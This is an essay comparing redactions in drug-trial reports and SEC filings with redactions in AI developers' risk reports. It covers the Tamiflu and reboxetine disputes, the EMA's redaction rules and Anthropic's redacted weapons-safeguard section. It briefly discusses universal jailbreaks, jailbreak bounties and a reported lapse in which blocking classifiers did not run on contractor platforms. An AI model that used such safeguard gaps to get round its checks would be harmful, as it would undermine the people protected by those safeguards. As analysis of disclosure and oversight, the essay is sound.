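# Redacted clinical study reports and confidential securities filings as precedents for AI disclosure

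## What the public and full versions of a report contain

Redaction is the removal of passages from a document before its release. Companies produce many redacted documents, mostly because regulators require them to disclose information they would rather keep private. Drug makers send trial results to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which assess whether a medicine should go on sale. Companies whose shares trade in the United States file accounts and contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what they tell investors. Many of these documents have a full version and a public version with passages removed. Developers of advanced AI systems have recently begun to publish similar documents, called risk reports, in which they assess the catastrophic risks of their own models and the safeguards on them.

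One such gap is in the *Risk Report* (February 2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One chapter covers the risk that a model might help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It describes the protections around Anthropic's more capable models, including classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time, vetting of customers who are exempt from the classifiers, bounties for outsiders who find ways past them, and, in section 4.5.2.7, measures to prevent theft of the model itself. Section 4.5.2.8 contains only a bracketed line, "Section redacted for public safety considerations", and the table of contents skips its number. Just below, the third item in a list of five changes to these protections is only the word "Redacted", with no reason given.

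A reader of the public version can check some of the text around the missing section 4.5.2.8. For example, Anthropic writes that it pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions), and anyone who has taken part in the bounty programme could confirm or dispute that. For the section itself, the reader knows only its place in a list of safeguards and the reason it is missing. The public version doesn't show how long the section is, or whether the protection it describes works or has a known weakness. The chapter concludes that the models' contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible", and that conclusion may or may not depend partly on the missing section.

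### Three kinds of document

A clinical study report is a full account of one drug trial, written for regulators and often thousands of pages long with its appendices. Its layout follows E3, a 1995 guideline from the ICH (now the International Council for Harmonisation), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. E3 specifies a synopsis, then sections on ethics, the people who ran the trial, its objectives, its design, the patients, the drug's efficacy, its safety, and the overall conclusions. After these come tables, then appendices with the protocol (the trial plan written in advance), the blank form for recording each patient's data, the statistical methods, and patient-by-patient listings. A journal article on the same trial may run to ten pages, and its authors choose which outcomes and side effects to cover. The writers of a clinical study report have far less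 choice, because E3 requires an account of the patients who dropped out and of every death and serious adverse event. A reader with the protocol can also compare what the investigators planned to measure with what they reported.

SEC rules may require a company to attach a contract that matters to its business, such as a drug licence or a large supply agreement, as an exhibit to one of its filings. The exhibit is the agreement itself, which was not written to inform the public, with its definitions, obligations and termination clauses, minus whatever the company has cut. The cuts tend to be small. A reader who sees a royalty clause with the percentage removed knows what kind of fact is missing and roughly what range it must fall in. The contract is on file because it is material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable investor's judgment, but SEC staff state in the SEC's *Confidential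 Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019) that they do not permit a company to omit material information from an exhibit. A company that cuts words from a material contract is therefore in effect claiming that those words would not matter to an investor.

No outside body has set a standard layout for AI risk reports, as the ICH did for clinical trial reports. Anthropic sets the contents of its own reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that commits it to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must cover the threats the company considers, evidence about its models' capabilities and behavior, the safeguards and how well they work, and any other factor material to the analysis. It must also give Anthropic's reasoning about the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

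The result reads more like an argument than a record. In the February chapter on weapons, for example, Anthropic reasons roughly as follows:

1. Making a biological weapon takes a non-expert months.
2. Such a person would therefore need help over dozens of queries, spread across weeks or longer.
3. So the jailbreaks to worry about most are those that work across the whole subject and leave the model's abilities intact.
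4. Safeguards that make such jailbreaks hard to find and keep using therefore remove much of the risk.

Anthropic concedes that the second step might be wrong, since someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. An outside biologist can dispute that step because it is published. An omission from a risk report can therefore do more damage than one of the same length elsewhere. Readers can still use the other tables in a clinical study report when one is missing, but they can't judge the conclusion of an argument when a premise is missing, however much of the remaining text is published.

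### Commercial value, privacy and hazard

The reasons for redacting differ most in who suffers if the text comes out.

Disclosing commercial information, such as a price, a manufacturing process or a method of training a model, can harm the company that owns the document, or sometimes its business partner, and help a competitor. The EMA calls this commercially confidential information. The company knows best how much disclosure would harm it, but it also has the strongest motive to exaggerate. The harm is financial and usually fades as the information ages, so SEC staff require a company that applies for confidential treatment, which is permission to keep part of a filing from the public, to justify the period it requests.

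Privacy protects people who did not write the document and have no say in its release. In a clinical study report, these are mainly the patients, whom a neighbour or an insurer might recognise from their age, a rare diagnosis and an admission date. Anonymising the report can often protect them and keep most of the science, because the analysis seldom depends on who a given patient is. It does remove some detail, so the EMA also publishes each company's account of how it anonymised the data and how much that reduced their usefulness to researchers, according to the agency's *Clinical data publication*.

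Anthropic gave hazard as its ground for section 4.5.2.8. Hazardous information could help a reader cause serious harm. The victims of an attack would have no connection with the company and will probably never have heard of the document. They cannot object to a disclosure in advance, and nobody can undo it afterwards. It is also hard to predict when such information will stop being dangerous. A workable route to a pathogen may remain dangerous for decades, whereas a flaw in a classifier stops mattering once engineers fix it.

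These grounds overlap in practice. Suppose an AI developer knows of a weakness in its safeguards. Describing it publicly would help attackers, embarrass the developer, and perhaps teach rivals something. The developer may have a sound public safety reason for redacting the description, but it also benefits from the redaction, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives. In its April 2026 risk update on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic candidly gave both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for its redactions, but readers cannot tell from this alone which reason applies to which redaction.

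Anthropic's policy also lists legal compliance as a ground for redaction, giving export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties as examples. Legal compliance is better understood as a duty than as a further kind of harm, since export controls on AI mostly exist to prevent hazards and confidentiality clauses mostly exist to protect commercial value. When someone questions a redaction, it matters whether a law or a contract requires it, because a company can ask a customer to waive a confidentiality clause.

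### Gaps that show and gaps that do not

A marked redaction shows the reader that something is missing, but marks vary in how much else they reveal. In the trial documents that the EMA publishes, a light blue box labelled "PPD" covers personal data and a black box with a red "CCI" label covers commercially confidential information. The reader can see where text was removed and why, and can guess its length from the size of the box. Anthropic's marks in February were less informative. For instance, a footnote to the statement that a few hundred users have exemptions from the classifiers says that "some content" is missing for reasons of public safety. The missing content could be as short as a customer's name or as long as several paragraphs of explanation.

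An unmarked omission is a passage that appears in the full version but has been removed from the public one without any indication. SEC staff guidance requires a company that applies for confidential treatment to show where it has cut an exhibit, and Anthropic's policy commits it to disclosing the existence of each redaction. A reader who has only the public version can rarely verify that a company has done this. In the February report, for example, Anthropic refers the reader to "Appendix 7.12" for details on the security of its models, but the appendices end at 7.9 and the details are in 7.8. Most likely somebody renumbered the appendices and missed a cross-reference, but a reader cannot rule out from the public version alone that some appendices were removed before publication.

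This uncertainty affects how even friendly readers judge such reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) took a moderately positive view of Anthropic's August report, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

An omission can also be open and systematic. The EMA normally publishes three appendices to each clinical study report: the protocol, the sample form for patient data and the documentation of the statistical methods. It does not normally publish the patient-by-patient listings. No black box marks their absence, so a reader has to know the agency's policy to know they are missing. The omission is not deceptive, because the policy sets out what the public package contains.

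Some evidence is missing from both the public and full versions because nobody wrote it into the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one case. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The February report came out during this period. In August, Anthropic wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Lifting every redaction in February would therefore not have revealed the problem.

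This limits what anyone can learn from access to the full version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they used only the company's internal version of the August report. They write for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has acted as an external reviewer, meaning an outside organisation that sees all or most of the full version and publishes its opinion. A reviewer who sees only the report can establish whether the redactions hide anything important and whether the reasoning is coherent, but not whether the company included everything it knew, let alone everything it should have found out. That requires material from outside the report, which METR had on an earlier occasion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists among its evidence a draft of an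 internal review and replies to more than two dozen questions.

The same limit applies to medicines and securities. A complete clinical study report will not include a side effect that a patient mentioned but the investigators did not record, and an unredacted contract will not show a promise that the parties made by telephone. Redaction rules govern what the public version may leave out of the full version, while inspections, audits and laws against fraud address whether the full version matches the facts.

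### Four questions for every case

Trial reports, contracts and AI risk reports differ in so many ways that a comparison needs some fixed points. These four questions apply to all of them:

1. **Who holds the full version?** It may be a regulator with legal powers, a reviewer whom the company chose, the company's own staff, or nobody outside a small group of executives. If no independent person has the complete text, nobody can catch an unmarked omission.
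2. **What test must a redaction pass?** A company might have to show that disclosure would cause it a specific harm, or only that it usually keeps such information private. The test might also weigh the reader's need to know, or ignore it. It matters too whether anyone applies the test before publication or only after a complaint.
3. **Who can challenge it?** Candidates include the regulator, a court, a journalist, a rival, a patient and an investor. A right to challenge is worth little to someone who cannot afford to use it or who has no way of knowing that a passage is missing.
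4. **What was learned when hidden text came out?** The first three questions concern rules. This one concerns results, and the only way to answer it is to set the released text beside the public version and see whether a reasonable reader would have changed their mind.

Redacted text mostly becomes public because somebody suspected that it mattered and fought for its release, sometimes for years. Few people go to court over a redaction that looks unimportant, so the known cases are far from a random sample of all redactions. They can prove that a redaction has concealed something important, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

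## Tamiflu: what reviewers found in the full trial reports

The best-known fight over withheld clinical study reports concerned oseltamivir, an influenza drug that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. Before the 2009 pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it. The US Department of Health and Human Services predicted that, besides shortening the illness, the drug would reduce hospital admissions and save lives. Regulators in Australia and Europe accepted that it reduced flu complications.

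*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of these claims to a single 2003 paper by Kaiser and colleagues. Kaiser's team pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s and reported fewer complications and hospital admissions among people who took the drug. Most of the trials were unpublished, so readers had little beyond the pooled result. The FDA knew the same trials and had reached the opposite view. It approved the drug in 1999 but required Roche to state on the label that the trials had not shown a reduction in complications, and it cited the company for illegally claiming otherwise. Outsiders could not tell which reading was right because companies and regulators treated study reports as confidential.

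### How the reviewers got the reports

Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar were involved in the dispute they describe. They belonged to a team that assesses flu drugs for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the trials of a treatment and evaluate them together. In autumn 2009 they asked Roche for the data behind the 2003 paper. Roche replied that another group was already starting a similar analysis. It also offered the reviewers a contract requiring them to keep both the data and the contract's existence secret, which they declined to sign. In December, after they had voiced in the *BMJ* their doubts about complications, Roche publicly promised "full study reports" for the ten trials "within the coming days".

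In 2010 the reviewers received about 3,200 pages, without the trial protocols or the full history of changes to them. According to the reviewers, Roche then kept changing its reasons for withholding the rest. In August 2010 the company cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property, questioned the independence of some members of the team, and complained that they had copied journalists into their emails. In April 2011 it wrote, "You have all the detail you need to undertake a review", and added that assessing detailed data was the job of regulators.

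That last argument assumed that regulators had the data, but the EMA did not have the full study reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. Assurances that regulators have seen all the data are therefore worth checking, even when regulators have the legal power to demand it.

The EMA, which had opened its files to such requests in 2010, sent the team tens of thousands of pages in 2011. Doshi and colleagues found no commercially sensitive information in them, although the agency had redacted very little. By April 2014 the team had 107 study reports on oseltamivir and a similar drug, zanamivir. The reports came from the EMA, Roche and zanamivir's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, and the team put them all online.

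From 2010 the reviewers worked from study reports instead of journal articles, because the articles had misled them. Some articles mentioned no serious adverse events when the study reports for the same trials recorded them. Some trials appeared in journals only ten years after they ended. The study reports also let the reviewers count the trials, which nobody could do from the literature, and see what the placebo capsules contained.

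### The 2014 results

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, analysed 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. The reviewers' companion paper in the *BMJ*, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), has the same main results for adults who took the drug as treatment:

| Outcome | Oseltamivir compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
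|---|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | 16.8 hours shorter | 8.4 to 25.1 hours |
| Admission to hospital | No significant difference (0.15 percentage points) | From almost one point fewer to almost one point more |
| Pneumonia, unconfirmed | 1.00 point fewer, or 1 patient in 100 | 0.22 to 1.49 points |
| Nausea | 3.66 points more, or 1 patient in 28 | 0.90 to 7.39 points |
| Vomiting | 4.56 points more, or 1 patient in 22 | 2.39 to 7.58 points |

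The drug shortened the illness from about 7 days to 6.3. It shortened the illness by about 29 hours in otherwise healthy children, but had no measurable benefit in children with asthma. People who took oseltamivir to prevent flu were less likely to develop symptoms, but the reviewers found no evidence that it reduced transmission. This gap in the evidence mattered for stockpiles because the World Health Organization's plan for stopping a new pandemic early relied on giving the drug to whole populations.

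The pneumonia row needs the most care because the reduction of one in 100, which would be worthwhile if the pneumonia were real, rests on what patients told the investigators. None of the trials defined pneumonia, and none of the treatment trials reported an effect on pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not statistically significant. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials "do not settle the question" of complications. Readers of the 2003 paper could not have known about this weakness because only the study reports contained the relevant forms and definitions.

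### What the full reports could not settle

Roche called the analysis flawed the next day, and in October 2014 it published a 69-page response. In 2015 Dobson, Whitley, Pocock and Monto published a more substantial reply in the *Lancet*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of trials) funded by an unrestricted grant from Roche. They had individual records for 4,328 patients from nine trials and concentrated on those with laboratory evidence of influenza. In that group the drug shortened the illness by 25.2 hours. It also reduced chest complications that needed antibiotics from 8.7% of patients to 4.9%, and hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%. Their findings on nausea and vomiting closely matched Cochrane's.

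Much of the difference comes from whom each team counted. Cochrane counted everyone who entered a trial with flu-like symptoms, including those who turned out to have something else. This is close to the situation of a doctor who prescribes without a test. Dobson's team argued that a drug against the flu virus can only help people who have the virus, so including the others makes the measured effect smaller. When they counted everyone, the gain fell to 17.8 hours, an hour more than Cochrane's estimate.

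Restricting the analysis to infected patients is reasonable, but it carries a risk in these trials. Roche's investigators counted a patient as infected if a culture grew the virus or if the patient's antibodies rose at least fourfold. Jefferson and colleagues found that fewer patients on oseltamivir had such a rise. If the drug suppresses antibodies, some infected patients who took it would not be counted as infected, and the two groups being compared would no longer be the ones that randomisation created.

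*Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) combined newer trials, some of them independent of Roche, with eight unpublished Roche study reports from the set that the *BMJ* hosts. The 2014 release was therefore still useful nine years later. Among 6,166 infected outpatients in 15 trials, the risk of hospital admission with oseltamivir was 0.79 times the risk without it, but the interval (0.48 to 1.29) was compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none. The industry-sponsored trials alone did suggest fewer admissions among infected patients. When the researchers counted everyone in the Roche trials instead of only the infected, the ratio was 0.68 and the interval (0.40 to 1.14) included no effect.

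Fewer than 1 in 100 of the untreated patients went to hospital, so even 15 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Hanula and colleagues calculated that a trial would need about 30,700 people at that level of risk to reliably detect a 30% reduction in hospital admissions. Even complete study reports cannot remove this uncertainty, because the trials enrolled too few patients.

These trials also did not cover the patients for whom a stockpile matters most. Critics of the Cochrane review pointed out that most participants were healthy people with mild illness. The evidence on severe illness comes mainly from observational studies. One of these, *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* (Bai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), compared 11,073 hospital patients and found that those who received the drug within two days of admission had a risk of death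 1.8 percentage points lower, after adjustment. Doctors chose who got the drug, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and the researchers call for trials.

Health agencies mostly kept their advice unchanged. A timeline from CEBM, the Oxford centre whose director was one of the reviewers, shows that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend the drug and England's chief medical officer defended the stockpile. NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, thought the new review was unlikely to change its recommendations. Disclosure settled how many trials there were, roughly how much time the drug saves and how often it makes people sick, but it did not show that the drug was useless. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016) describes general agreement on a benefit of up to one day, and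 continuing disagreement about whether the drug acts specifically on the virus. The argument about complications is now about definitions and populations, which any competent statistician can examine in the reports instead of having to trust a summary.

### What shorter accounts leave out

Several research teams have compared journal articles with the study reports for the same trials to measure how much articles usually omit, which Tamiflu alone cannot show. The broadest comparison comes from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses medicines for the country's public health insurance system. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues, 2012) describes how IQWiG staff checked documents from 16 assessments for 12 basic items, such as how patients were randomised and what adverse events occurred.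 The study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, and the journal articles on 46%.

The limited space in journal articles affects the reporting of harms most. *Reporting of harms outcomes* (Hodkinson, Gamble and Tudur Smith, 2016) compared journal articles with study reports for five trials of the weight-loss drug orlistat, another Roche product. The average article had about 760 words on safety and the average study report about 4,660. One trial's article listed 17 of the 18 kinds of adverse event. The articles for three others listed 5% or fewer, and one of those listed none.

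The orlistat omissions were fairly harmless. All the missing events were mild to moderate, and the researchers describe them as unrelated to the drug. Where an article and a study report both gave a number, the two almost always agreed. Still, nothing in the articles indicated that their lists were partial, which should concern readers because only someone with the study report could have learned that the omissions were trivial. Four of the study reports also lacked a page at first, which Roche described as confidential but supplied when the researchers asked again.

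The omissions are harder to dismiss in cancer trials. In *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports*, Paludan-Müller, Créquit and Boutron (2021) looked for basic safety figures in each public source for 42 trials of 13 newer cancer drugs. All 37 available study reports gave the number of patients with at least one serious adverse event, but only 16 of the 32 trials with journal articles reported it in the article. The number of deaths that investigators attributed to adverse events appeared in 34 of the 37 study reports and in articles for 12 of the 32 trials. In 18 of the 20 trials where both the report and the article gave the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects, the numbers differed. Different cut-off dates may explain some of these differences, since articles usually appear earlier. The typical delay after a trial's main completion date was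 2.2 years for an article and 4.3 for a study report, and in the meantime doctors have only the less complete account.

*Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?* (Rohner, Grabik and colleagues, 2017) gives the best sense of when access matters. It examines erythropoiesis-stimulating agents, drugs that raise the red blood cell count and are given to anaemic cancer patients partly to make them feel better. On a questionnaire about anaemia symptoms, a difference of at least 4 points counts as noticeable to patients. The published comparisons showed an average gain of 5.51 points, while six unpublished comparisons in the agency's files showed a gain of 0.20, practically nothing. Pooling all of them reduced the gain to 3.21, below the threshold. The fuller evidence supported giving the drugs to improve patients' quality of life much less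 clearly than the published evidence did.

The same team compared 127 outcomes that appeared both in public sources and in the EMA's documents. They found discrepancies in 80 of them (63%), but these had little effect on the pooled estimates. The largest numerical shift they describe was for blood clots and related events. The relative risk was 1.52 in the public data and 1.22 in the EMA's, partly because the two sources grouped the events differently. The withheld documents therefore made the drugs look slightly safer on this measure. Small discrepancies between public and full versions are thus common and often unimportant. The conclusion changed because of results that were missing from the public sources altogether.

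These comparisons are limited to the reports researchers manage to get. Hodkinson's team found 31 orlistat trials and obtained study reports for five, and Rohner's found 94 trials and got documents for 17. Full reports can also cover harms poorly. Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson (2020), in *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, obtained 24 of the 50 reports they wanted and judged that serious harms were incompletely reported for 72% of participants. In the seven studies from one manufacturer, the reports covered serious harms only for the 14 days after each injection.

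### Reboxetine and the no-credit rule

The Cochrane team spent more than four years collecting documents, which few readers can do. IQWiG's *Preliminary report on antidepressants published* (2009) shows a less laborious way to deal with missing evidence. The institute had to judge three antidepressants from three companies and asked each company for its trial data.

GlaxoSmithKline supplied complete study reports for bupropion, and IQWiG found that the drug had a proven benefit over placebo but did worse than a rival, venlafaxine. Essex Pharma left out some information on mirtazapine, and IQWiG published favourable results for it with a warning that the missing trials might change them. Pfizer refused even to list its trials of reboxetine. IQWiG's own literature search found at least 16, with about 4,600 patients, but it could get usable data on only about 1,600 of them. It declined to analyse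 those data and declared the drug's benefit unproven. According to IQWiG's *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009), the company gave no reason for its refusal.

Pfizer and Essex Pharma handed over the missing material after this became public. Five months later, IQWiG's *Antidepressants* (2009) gave the final verdicts. Across 17 trials, it found no proof that reboxetine helped in short-term treatment or in preventing relapse. It did find proof of harm, since more patients quit because of side effects on reboxetine than on placebo. The published trials alone had appeared to show a benefit, but by a calculation that Wieseler and colleagues cite, they had overstated the advantage over placebo by up to 115%.

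IQWiG's conclusion on mirtazapine, by contrast, did not change when the missing documents came in, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review by institute staff. Both companies had withheld data, but only one had something to lose by releasing it, so anyone who assumed the worst about both drugs would have been wrong about mirtazapine.

As with oseltamivir, complete data did not end the argument over reboxetine. PharmaTimes' *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine* reported that Pfizer maintained it had disclosed its results to regulators and that the drug worked. In *Reboxetine*, Britain's medicines regulator objected that the published meta-analysis had left a pivotal positive trial out of its calculation of benefit because the trial's result was an outlier. The regulator did not think that was a good enough reason to drop a valid study. Outsiders can now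 take a side in this disagreement about method because both parties are arguing about the same trials.

IQWiG's approach implies a rule that claims get no credit unless they can be checked. This is stricter than trusting a company's summary, but it doesn't treat missing data as evidence against the drug. A verdict of "not proven" leaves open that the drug works, and the company can change the verdict at any time by producing the evidence. Before 2009, the rule would have credited oseltamivir with shortening the illness, which the FDA accepted, but not with preventing complications. Governments might still have bought some, but they would have known that the drug was not proven to prevent complications.

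The rule only works under certain conditions. IQWiG had to know that the missing trials existed, which it learned from its own search without Pfizer's help. Its verdict also carried weight because it advises the committee that decides which drugs German public insurance pays for. A blogger applying the same rule has much less leverage. The rule can also be unfair for a while, as it would have been if reboxetine had proved effective and patients had gone without it for those five months.

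Applying the rule to the redacted section 4.5.2.8 in Anthropic's February report means judging the case for low risk as if the safeguard described there did not exist. If the rest of the argument still holds, the reader loses little from the redaction. Otherwise, the low rating is unproven for anyone outside the company until an independent reviewer has read the section.

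## The European Medicines Agency: how a company must justify each redaction

The EMA could send the Tamiflu reviewers tens of thousands of pages in 2011 because two other researchers had just won a three-year dispute with the agency over secrecy. In June 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen, asked it for the study reports and protocols of 15 placebo-controlled trials of two slimming drugs, rimonabant and orlistat. They explain in *Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency* (2011) that many weight measurements were missing from the trials, and that they wanted to test how much the results depended on the gaps. They also wanted to compare the protocols and unpublished results with what journals had published.

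The agency refused because it thought release would harm the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies and can recommend a remedy but not impose one. The EMA then explained in more detail that a rival could use the reports to start work on a similar drug or to learn a company's long-term plans. It said that removing personal data would take too much effort, since the file on one of the drugs ran to about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages, and that what remained would be worthless to the researchers. It also argued that judging whether medicines are safe and effective was its own task, which it did not share with the public.

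Gøtzsche and Jørgensen could easily answer some of the EMA's objections. They wanted 15 reports, not the whole file, and Denmark's medicines agency had already given them 56 reports, totalling 14,309 pages, on a third slimming drug. Showing a public interest was harder. EU rules require an agency to release even commercially sensitive documents if the public interest in them is strong enough, and the EMA argued that the person requesting them must prove this. The researchers couldn't prove that the reports contained anything important because they hadn't read them. They could only point out that the number of patients in the main orlistat trials differed between the journals, the EMA's website and the FDA's website.

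The European Ombudsman first asked whether disclosure would harm the companies. Under EU case law, an agency that withholds a document must show that release would "specifically and actually undermine" a protected interest, and the risk must be foreseeable, not hypothetical. The public interest in disclosure needs to be weighed only if the agency can show this. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the files in October 2009, and the Ombudsman concluded that they contained no commercially confidential information, so the public interest did not need to be weighed. The researchers had been saying much the same for two years, but they were relying on experience with other trials, while the inspectors had the right to read the full version of these files.

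The inspection followed a failed attempt at compromise. In 2008 the EMA had told the Ombudsman that its rules gave it no basis for confidentiality agreements or for treating applicants differently according to their motives. Under that interpretation, it could release the reports either to everyone, including rival companies, or to nobody. The Ombudsman, Nikiforos Diamandouros, was not convinced, and in January 2009 he suggested that the agency could show the researchers the reports privately for their study. A month later the EMA again refused all access.

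In June 2010 the Ombudsman publicly accused the EMA of maladministration, and at the end of August the agency agreed to release the reports. By the researchers' count, they had spent 1,028 of the 1,158 days since their first request waiting for replies. The reports arrived in February 2011, two years after the European Commission had withdrawn rimonabant's authorisation. The EMA had recommended suspending the drug in 2008, and it told the Ombudsman that this showed its oversight was working. That is a fair point, but doctors could still prescribe rimonabant for more than a year after the researchers first asked to check its trials.

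### Release on request

Under Policy 0043, which the EMA adopted on 30 November 2010, anyone can obtain the agency's files on centrally authorised medicines on request, without giving a reason. The agency consults the company that owns the documents and removes personal data and whatever it accepts as commercially confidential. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA treated most study reports as confidential commercial information.

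Researchers who have a right to request trial data may still be refused or wait years for it. In *Open data 5 years on*, Doshi and Jefferson (2016) describe 12 requests they made between 2011 and 2015 for trial data on 29 medicines and vaccines. Eleven produced documents, totalling roughly 119,000 pages in 98 batches. The agency initially refused four requests but allowed three on appeal. For the nine requests it had finished answering, the typical wait for the last page was 43 weeks, and the longest was 186.

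The researchers' first request, for the Tamiflu reports, went best. The EMA sent 16 reports with no redactions, in four batches, within four months. A later request, for reports on two vaccines and an antiviral, had produced 22 batches in almost a year, averaging 289 pages each. The researchers had to assemble single reports from several batches, and they struggled to keep up with the deadline of 15 working days to object to the redactions in each batch.

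All ten later releases contained redactions. Most hid names and patient numbers, though inconsistently, and some hid laboratory methods, lot numbers or the identifying numbers of other studies. A few redactions were so extensive that the researchers could not guess what they covered. Parts of the documents were missing from four releases, and in two more the researchers couldn't tell whether anything was missing. They asked the EMA to publish a list of the documents it holds, which would let requesters notice such gaps. Still, they judged that they had received what they asked for in eight of the 12 requests.

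### How a redaction gets approved

Policy 0070, which the EMA adopted in October 2014, removed the need to ask. It covers applications that companies submitted from January 2015, and the agency published the first reports in October 2016. The procedure now runs as follows for a new medicine:

1. While the application is under review, the EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to object to any of them.
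2. No later than 30 days after the EMA's scientific committee gives its opinion on the medicine, the company submits those documents with its proposed redactions highlighted but still legible. It adds a table justifying the commercial redactions in each document, and a report on how it anonymised the patients.
3. The EMA accepts or rejects each commercial redaction and comments on the anonymisation.
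4. The company sends a final version that follows the agency's conclusions, and the EMA publishes it with the boxes labelled "CCI" and "PPD". The deadline is 120 days after the committee's opinion.

Because the EMA holds the full version, it can check for missing pages as well as excessive redaction. It found problems in the final packages for 19 of the first 54 dossiers and sent them back. Incorrect privacy redactions were the most common problem, but some companies had left out pages they were supposed to publish, according to the EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018).

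Companies justify commercial redactions mainly in a justification table. Each row gives the page, the section, the exact words the company wants to redact, and its reason. The last two columns are for the EMA's decision and explanation. Until 2025, another column named the category of information, such as analytical methods or the rationale for developing the product. The EMA dropped that column, as its *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance on the implementation’* (2025) records. The column had mattered little, because belonging to a category had never been enough to justify a redaction.

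A company's justification for a redaction must connect particular words to a particular harm. The EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2018) gives the example of a company that wants to protect its plans to test a drug against another disease. The company must describe the programme and explain how the words in question would reveal it. Saying that it has not yet applied for approval in that disease isn't enough, particularly as companies have often already announced such plans in trial registers and on their own websites. The agency also lists justifications it would reject, including that the text has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, that the company spent a lot of time and money on a method, and that information about a drug's safety profile "can be interpreted out of context".

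Some information is off limits for commercial redaction almost regardless of the argument. The EMA will not normally let a company hide:

- what a trial set out to measure, and how the company chose the number of patients
- the protocol and any changes to it
- the statistical methods, including how the analysts handled missing data
- side effects, even if the product's official information does not mention them
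- the results of audits and inspections during the trial
- advice from regulators about the use for which the company sought approval.

The agency justifies this list by saying that readers need such information to judge how a trial was run, how reliable its results are, and the reasoning behind both the company's claims and the decision on the drug. A company can therefore redact a manufacturing detail much more easily than information its case for approval depends on.

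Five standard codes cover the grounds for rejection. The EMA counted how often it used each one in the policy's first year:

| Ground for rejection | What the agency has concluded | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | Anyone can find the information on a website, in a trial register or in the literature | 172 |
| Common knowledge | The text reflects standard practice or published guidelines | 61 |
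| Public interest | Readers need the information to understand the trial, the drug or the decision | 57 |
| Insufficient justification | The company has not shown how release would harm it | 216 |
| Irrelevant justification | The reason does not match the text | 50 |

The numbers add up to more than the 345 rejected proposals because some failed on several grounds. About half of the rejected proposals concerned text that was already public, which suggests that companies often marked passages out of habit without checking. The agency seldom relied on the public interest to reject a proposal. As in the slimming-drug case, most claims of commercial harm failed before anyone had to weigh them against patients' interests.

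### What the 0.01% figure measures

In that first year, from October 2016 to October 2017, the EMA published 54 dossiers on 50 medicines, totaling 1,308,244 pages. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, and the agency accepted 24% of them. The accepted redactions appeared on 134 pages, about 0.01% of the total. They mostly covered details of laboratory methods, future development plans, contracts with suppliers, and the composition or manufacture of the product.

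The figure is good evidence that study reports contain few commercial secrets that companies can justify redacting, but weaker evidence of how much the EMA's review achieved. Companies proposed commercial redactions in only 145 of 3,279 documents, so most would have been published without any even if the agency had accepted every proposal. Having to justify each redaction in writing probably discouraged many proposals, but there is no comparison group to show how many. Also, 12 of the 54 dossiers were for generics, whose makers usually run much smaller trials than developers of new drugs.

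Companies can also keep the figure low by writing their reports differently. In Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*, a senior official at the drug maker Janssen advises them to leave confidential information out of study reports. This may do no harm if the information is a supplier's price. The E3 guideline limits what companies can omit, since it specifies what a report must contain, but any information they do omit cannot be counted as redacted.

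Outsiders can't check the agency's individual decisions either, because the EMA does not publish the completed justification tables (EMA, *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance*, 2025). A reader who finds a black box learns that the company claimed commercial confidentiality and that the agency agreed, but not why. The box is about as uninformative as the line that replaced section 4.5.2.8 of Anthropic's February report, but in the EMA's case an official with the full text has read the reason for the redaction and could have rejected it.

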